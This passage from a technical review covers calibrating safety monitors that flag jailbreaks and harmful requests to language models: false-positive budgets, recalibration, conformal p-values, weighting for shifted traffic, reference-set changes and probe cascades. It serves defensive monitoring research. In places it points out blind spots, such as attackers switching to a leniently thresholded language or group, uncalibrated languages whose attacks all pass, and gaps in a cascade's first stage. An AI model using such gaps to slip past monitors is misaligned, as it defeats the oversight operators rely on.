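This method also picks out inputs that are merely unfamiliar. In a demonstration on an image classifier, ordinary pictures, backdoored pictures and pictures from outside the training data formed separate clusters. This separation helps an investigator who can examine each cluster, but a low correlation with the trusted set doesn't show which cluster is harmful. Keenan and colleagues suggest that a defender who has collected examples of anomalous behaviour could also measure how strongly a new input correlates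 with those, which again requires information about harm.

All three studies report their main language-model results as AUROCs, which do not establish how the detectors would perform at a low false-positive rate. If scores for benign and anomalous inputs were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.95 would correspond to a TPR of about 50% at an FPR of 1% and 22% at 0.1%. Mahalanobis distance on Llama 3.1 had a mean AUROC of 0.741, which under the same assumption would correspond to a TPR of about 8% at an FPR of 1%. The exceptions are some arithmetic tasks with an AUROC of 1.000, where the detectors would work at almost any FPR.

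Even these estimates assume a threshold set on the hard harmless questions. An operator would have only the easy, trusted ones, and a threshold set on those could flag most of the hard questions that the model answers correctly. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that this may make choosing a threshold difficult, and they report AUROC to avoid choosing one. An evaluator could still use their data to test the operator's situation by setting the threshold for a 1% FPR on Alice's easy questions, then counting how many of Alice's hard questions and how many of Bob's the detector flags.

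## Recalibration and other remedies, and what they cost

### Recalibrating on recent traffic

The simplest response to a benign shift is to collect recent harmless traffic and reset the threshold using its scores. This requires no new model or harmful cases, and it returns the FPR to the budget for as long as traffic stays like the new sample, but it usually lowers the TPR.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured this price by moving thresholds from curated prompts to real users' prompts. For the linear probe, with a budget of 5% both times, the results on real users' prompts were:

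| Model | FPR, curated threshold | FPR, recalibrated | Mean TPR, curated threshold | Mean TPR, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 4.0% | 0.954 | 0.705 |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 3.0% | 0.880 | 0.683 |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 2.8% | 0.765 | 0.506 |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 5–6% | 0.765 | 0.403 |

On a service with 1,000,000 requests and ten attacks a day, recalibrating the Llama 2 probe would remove about 158,000 false alarms a day and let through two or three more attacks. Most operators would accept that trade. But 40,000 false alarms a day would remain, so a team that can review only 1,000 a day needs a much stricter threshold and will miss more attacks.

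Recent traffic comes without labels, so it may contain unnoticed harmful cases, which push the new threshold up just as mislabelled ones do. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out the size of the effect. With n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful cases in the calibration set,

average FPR ≤ α − [n₁ / (n₀ + 1)] · (1 − α − F₁)

where F₁ is the average share of the hidden harmful cases that score at or below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 calibration cases include five harmful ones, all above the threshold. With a budget of 0.1%, the FPR is then at most about 0.05%. In the normal model with attacks three standard deviations above harmless requests, that lowers the TPR from 0.46 to 0.39.

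At ten harmful requests per million, a random sample of 10,000 will rarely contain one, so most operators with a budget of 0.1% can ignore this problem. It matters if a wave of attacks falls within the sampling period, or if the budget is close to the share of requests that are harmful.

Deleting the highest-scoring cases without reading them is a poor fix. If the operator removes the top ten of 10,000 and all ten were harmless, the average FPR rises from 0.1% to about 0.19%. Bashari and colleagues saw the same inflation on real data. They got better results by having people label only the 50 or so highest-scoring cases and removing those that were outliers. Their analysis assumes that nobody planted the outliers hidden in the data to mislead the calibration. An operator who recalibrates automatically on unread traffic can't safely assume this.

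Recalibration also comes late, because someone first has to notice the shift. On the example service with a budget of 0.1%, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 32. If the FPR doubles everywhere, the change is obvious within hours. But if a new group sends 100 requests a day and the monitor flags 10% of them, the ten extra alarms a day take about 90 days to exceed three standard deviations of the cumulative total. An operator who counts that group separately would see them on the first day.

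Setting a reasonably precise 0.1% threshold requires 100,000 harmless cases. The example service can collect these in under three hours, but a service with 1,000 requests a day needs 100 days, and its traffic may have changed again by then.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

If harmless requests in one language or from one product score higher than the rest, the operator can give that group its own threshold. In the normal model, suppose a minority group sends 5% of harmless requests, its harmless scores are one standard deviation higher than the majority's, and the overall false-positive budget is 1%.

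| | One threshold (2.47) | Separate thresholds (2.33 and 3.33) |
|---|---|---|
| FPR, majority | 0.7% | 1% |
| FPR, minority | 7.1% | 1% |
| TPR, majority | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| TPR, minority, if its attacks also score one higher | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| TPR, minority, if its attacks score like all others | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Separate thresholds spare the minority's legitimate users most of their false alarms and catch more attacks from the majority. But if attacks in the minority's language score no higher than other attacks, the monitor catches 37% of attacks written in that language instead of 70% (last row). Users choose the language, length and format of their prompts, so harmful users can move to the group with the more lenient threshold. They can't switch as easily between products that require different accounts or contracts. An operator should measure the TPR on harmful cases from a group before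 relaxing that group's threshold.

Gao mentions two other arrangements. The first is a single threshold strict enough to keep every group within the budget, which in the example is 3.33 and lowers the majority's TPR to 0.37 as well. The second is a separate FPR budget for each group. If the operator allows the minority an FPR of 3%, the minority's TPR in the worse case rises from 0.37 to 0.55, while the overall FPR rises only to 1.1%. However, the minority's legitimate users are then falsely flagged at three times the rate of other legitimate users.

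Each group also needs its own calibration set. In Gao's test of agents hijacked through their tools, one monitor raised both of its false alarms on tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service. Its FPR was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall, but the groups were too small to calibrate separately. To be 95% sure of keeping the FPR within 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases per group. A 0.1% limit requires about 3,000 per group, or about 60,000 for twenty languages. Even then, each threshold may have a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, so the chance that at least one of the twenty does can be as high as 64%.

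### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods replace the raw score with a p-value, which says how unusual the score would be for a harmless case. With n harmless calibration cases,

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

The monitor flags a case if its p-value is at most α, the false-positive budget. If four of 4,999 calibration cases score at least as high as a new request, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(4,999 + 1), or 0.001, which is just low enough to flag the request when α is 0.1%.

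The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new harmless case were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, so the chance that p is at most α is no more than α. This holds for any distribution of scores and any detector, even one that scores at random, because the guarantee covers only false alarms and not the share of attacks caught.

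With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-positive limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases. With fewer, the monitor can never raise an alarm. With exactly 999, it flags only requests that score higher than every calibration case, so a single unusual prompt sets the threshold.

At a fixed budget, this rule flags the same cases as an ordinary threshold set with the (n + 1)α rule, so it catches no more attacks. But p-values also let the operator limit the share of alarms that are false. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for m requests, the operator chooses a target q, finds the largest k for which the kth-smallest p-value is at most k · q/m, and flags the k requests with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of false alarms is at most q, averaged over calibration sets.

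The procedure needs a lot of calibration data when harm is rare. To flag 18 of 1,000,000 requests with q at 50%, the operator needs p-values of at most 0.000009, which require at least 111,000 calibration cases. The procedure also needs a whole batch of requests, so it suits a daily review better than a monitor that must block answers immediately.

Operators might also combine the p-values from a day's traffic to test whether traffic has shifted. Bates and colleagues show that a standard method for this, Fisher's combination test, fails with conformal p-values because they all share one calibration set and so err in the same direction. When the new batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test meant to give false warnings 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time. Operators who didn't correct the test's cutoff would keep recalibrating unnecessarily.

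The basic guarantee holds only on average, so Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values. These are valid at every threshold at once for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. Detectors that use them sometimes catch fewer outliers.

None of these guarantees holds under a shift. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) lists this among the limits of its own certificates, and Gao's agent test is an example. The threshold was set from 100 calibration cases and should have kept the FPR under 8.9% with 95% confidence, but Gao measured 18.7%. Without a shift, the probability of a rate at least that high would have been about 0.2%.

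### Weighting the calibration cases

Some shifts only change the mix of traffic. If Spanish requests go from 1% to 20% of harmless traffic but are otherwise the same as before, the old calibration set still contains useful examples, in the wrong proportions. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift. Bashari and colleagues credit Tibshirani and colleagues with the conformal method for it, which gives each case x a weight w(x):

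p = [w(x) + total weight of calibration cases scoring at least as high] / [w(x) + total weight of all calibration cases]

The weight is a density ratio, which is the frequency of such cases in current harmless traffic divided by their frequency in the calibration data. In the example, a Spanish request has a weight of 20/1 = 20 and any other request has a weight of 80/99 ≈ 0.81. The guarantee holds again if the weights are correct.

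The weights make the calibration less precise. If the calibration set has 10,000 cases, 100 of them in Spanish, the weighted set is only about as informative as 2,150 equally weighted cases. The smallest p-value for a new Spanish request is 20/10,020, or 0.2%, so at a budget of 0.1% the monitor can't flag any Spanish request, however harmful. It would need about twice as many calibration cases to flag one.

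Operators also don't know the true ratios. They can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish old traffic from new and converting its probabilities into odds. Text is so varied that the classifier may separate the two almost perfectly, and then a handful of calibration cases gets nearly all the weight. Errors in the estimated ratios cause errors in the FPR.

The method fails for kinds of input absent from the calibration data. If no calibration case is in Swahili, the density ratio for Swahili is infinite, so the p-value is 1 and the monitor never flags a Swahili request. That keeps the FPR within budget but lets every Swahili attack through. If the estimated ratio is finite instead, the monitor compares Swahili requests with scores from other languages, and the guarantee no longer applies. Fixing this requires adding new harmless Swahili examples to the calibration data.

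### A conformal monitor for answers in progress

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied the conformal approach to answers as a model writes them. Their CRC Monitor, short for conformal risk control, uses a second model, called a verifier, to estimate after each step how likely the answer is to be safe. It raises an alarm as soon as one estimate falls below a threshold λ. With n safe calibration answers, λ is the largest value for which

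[n / (n + 1)] · (share of safe calibration answers flagged) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

This is the p-value rule applied to the lowest estimate in each answer, so a limit of 0.1% again requires at least 999 safe answers. The limit applies to the whole answer, so it stays the same for long answers, which the monitor checks more often. A stricter version of the monitor stays within the limit for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, but detects somewhat less.

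They tested it on mathematical solutions, where the failure is a wrong answer, and on two collections of harmful exchanges. The comparison was with e-valuator, a more complex method that fits a separate statistical model at each step and weighs the whole history of estimates. The CRC Monitor's average false-alarm rate stayed within the limits they set. They published the detection results mainly as graphs. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate figures for a limit of 20%:

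| Test | Failures caught, CRC Monitor | Failures caught, e-valuator | Share of output before the alarm, CRC Monitor | Share of output before the alarm, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful answers (FineHarm) | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations (Anthropic Red Teaming) | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

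The simple rule did about as well as the complex one in three of the four tests. The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. The verifier for FineHarm had been trained on the same kind of data, but Llama Guard, the verifier for the red-teaming conversations, had not. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the mathematics verifier with Mistral's confidence in its own words, which takes almost no computation, the share of failures caught at a limit of 30% fell from over 90% to about 50%.

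A 20% limit is far too loose for a public service because it would allow 200,000 false alarms per million requests. The calibration and test cases also came from the same data sets, so the experiments confirm the guarantee where it should hold but provide no evidence about shifted traffic.

The same method can limit missed failures instead of false alarms if the operator calibrates on unsafe answers. That might suit a severe harm, but the miss limit then determines the false-alarm rate, which was high when the limit was strict.

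### Changing the reference data

Unlike recalibration, which only moves the threshold, changing the reference data changes the scores, so it can help with harmful cases that no reasonable threshold would catch. Feng and colleagues' repair for Swahili took only 20 harmless examples and didn't lower recall, but Tehabsim and colleagues found much larger side effects when they added harmful references to MTK.

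At each layer of the model, MTK sorts its 1,600 reference prompts by distance from the new prompt and averages the positions of the nearest harmless ones. If the five nearest references are, in order, malicious, harmless, malicious, malicious and harmless, the harmless ones are in positions 2 and 5, and the average is 3.5. MTK scores the pattern of these averages across layers. Adding a reference can change the positions of the others, so references added for one kind of attack can affect the scores of all prompts.

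Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts that were shaped like the suffix family MTK had missed but did not appear in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. They reset the threshold to a 5% budget each time and averaged the results over three sets of references.

| Model | Suffix TPR, original | Suffix TPR, control | Suffix TPR, new references | Mean TPR of the other 11 families, original | Control | New references |
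|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.706 | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.564 |
| Llama 3 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.727 |
| Mistral | 0.438 | 0.357 | 0.324 | 0.472 | 0.417 | 0.095 |
| Vicuna | 0.011 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.563 | 0.559 | 0.492 |

On Llama 3, the new references raised detection of the suffix family from almost none to all. Two variants of the new references had the same effect, and across all three versions the mean for the other families fell from 0.785 to between 0.727 and 0.762. On Llama 2, the gain had almost no downside, because the other families lost no more than they did in the control.

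On Mistral, the same change didn't help with the suffix family, and the mean for the other eleven families fell from 0.472 to 0.095. The two variants did about as badly, at 0.120 and 0.138. A developer who had tested the change only on the other three models would have had no reason to expect this drop.

Even unintended changes to the references can affect detection. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew Mistral's references at random and kept everything else fixed, the TPR for the suffix family ranged from 0 to 1. They don't claim that the choice of references is always the largest source of variation, since the sampling of test prompts matters too. They recommend testing several random sets of references and reviewing their contents. After any change, the developer has to reset the threshold and measure every family again, because an average can hide losses. On Llama 3, the mean over all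 twelve families rose from 0.72 to 0.75 even though the mean over the other eleven fell.

For activation probes, the equivalent remedy is to train on the new kind of input. Kramár and colleagues did this for very long prompts with one probe design. The probe then missed 1.3% of long attacks, down from 88%, but its FPR on long harmless prompts rose from 0% to 1.2%. Training cost 22 times as much because the activations of such long prompts don't fit in processor memory. The probe with ten-token windows had nearly the same overall error after training on short prompts alone, so a better design can sometimes replace the extra data.

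### A second check on uncertain cases

A cascade uses an expensive check only when a cheap one gives an uncertain result. In the two-threshold design that Kramár and colleagues use for Gemini, a language model classifies only the requests whose probe scores fall between the thresholds, so the distance between the thresholds determines the cost. Their selected probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Sending more requests to Flash past the best setting made the results worse, so the probe must have correctly classified some requests that Flash got wrong. The error bars overlap for most settings, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

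When a benign shift causes extra false alarms, a cascade can correct some of them by using more computing. Anthropic's probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. In the normal model, a rise of one standard deviation in harmless scores would increase that to about 27%, so the second stage would need about five times as much computing. Users would notice little if the second stage judged the new requests correctly. The upper threshold in the Gemini design is more vulnerable to the shift because no second stage checks the requests that exceed it. If 0.1% of harmless requests normally exceed that threshold, the same rise would increase the share to 1.8%.

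The second stage helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first stage escalates 5% of harmless requests and the second, used alone, would flag 1%. If their errors are independent, the second stage flags 1% of the harmless requests it receives, and the cascade's FPR is 0.05%. If the first stage escalates every harmless request that the second would flag, the FPR is 1%, and the first stage saves computation but prevents no false alarms.

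Some evidence suggests that probes and separate classifiers make different errors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade could slightly outperform its own second stage, which they attribute to uncorrelated errors. In the later study of Anthropic's production monitor, Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted jailbreaks, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

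These correlations were measured on attacks, but false alarms come from harmless requests. A new kind of harmless traffic can raise the false-alarm rates of very different detectors at once. For example, the move from curated prompts to real users pushed the perplexity detector and most of the detectors that read the model's internals over their false-alarm budgets. An operator should therefore measure the overlap on shifted harmless traffic by counting how many of the first stage's false alarms the second stage repeats.

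In a cascade, the stronger model never receives an attack that the first stage lets through, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that even a small weakness in the first stage could help attackers. The lower threshold therefore has to be loose enough to catch nearly all known attacks, which limits how much compute the cascade saves.

### Testing for shift before release

Evaluators can find many of these problems before release by testing on traffic that differs from the calibration data in the way that future traffic might. They should hold out whole sources, such as a product, a language or a public collection, rather than split one data set at random, because a random split puts the same users, subjects and months in both halves. They should also keep every copy of a request on the same side of the split, since they can't know without checking whether repeated requests affect the results.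 Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a public benchmark also appeared in its training data, though removing them only lowered the TPR at a 5% budget from 0.72 to 0.71.

The Gemini study is a good model for this kind of split. Kramár and colleagues trained on ordinary traffic from one Google product and took the validation and test prompts from another. The ordinary validation prompts excluded coding, the ordinary test prompts were all about coding, and very long prompts appeared only in the test set. An evaluator with more sources can hold out each one in turn. The highest FPR among the held-out sources is a better guide than the average to the FPR a new group of users might produce, though that group's FPR could be higher still.

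The evaluator should test for shift over time in the same way, by calibrating on traffic up to a certain date and measuring the FPR in each later week. How quickly the FPR drifts shows how often the operator will have to recalibrate. A month-long shadow deployment like Anthropic's is a good opportunity to collect these figures.

Before looking at any test results, the evaluator should write down the budget, the unit that counts as one alarm and the lowest acceptable TPR. Gao required a TPR of 0.80 at budgets of both 5% and 10%, and no monitor met it. The evaluator then sets the threshold on the calibration data, freezes it together with the model and the reference data, and runs the test once.

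The results should list the realized FPR for each harmless source and the TPR for each kind of harm, all at the frozen threshold. For the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, they look like this:

| Harmless source | Realized FPR | Kind of attack | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short coding prompts | 0.7% | Short requests | 91% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | Requests within very long prompts | 97% |
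| Short security questions | 6.7% | Conversations over several turns | 74% |
| Security conversations over several turns | 11.5% | Published jailbreaks | 98% |
| | | Requests that a model rewrote as stories | 58% |

This probe would serve a general coding assistant much better than a security team, which is clear from such a table but not from the probe's single weighted error of 2.6%. The table should also include the number of cases. All the published rates for security conversations are multiples of 1/61, so that set probably has only 61 conversations, and the true FPR could be from about 6% to 22%.

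Next, the evaluator can recalibrate the threshold on part of each held-out source and measure the false-positive and true-positive rates again on the rest. If the true-positive rate stays high, the threshold was misplaced, and the operator can fix it with a modest sample. If the rate collapses, the source's normal activity scores too much like attacks, and the detector needs better scores or a second check.

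Some sources will have too little data for any of these remedies, and the evaluator should report that instead of a false-positive rate. In one of Gao's tests, only 23 independent harmless cases were available for calibration, while a 10% false-positive budget required at least 29. The software set the threshold to infinity, so the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reported that no valid threshold existed rather than giving a false-positive rate of zero, which would have looked like a perfect result.
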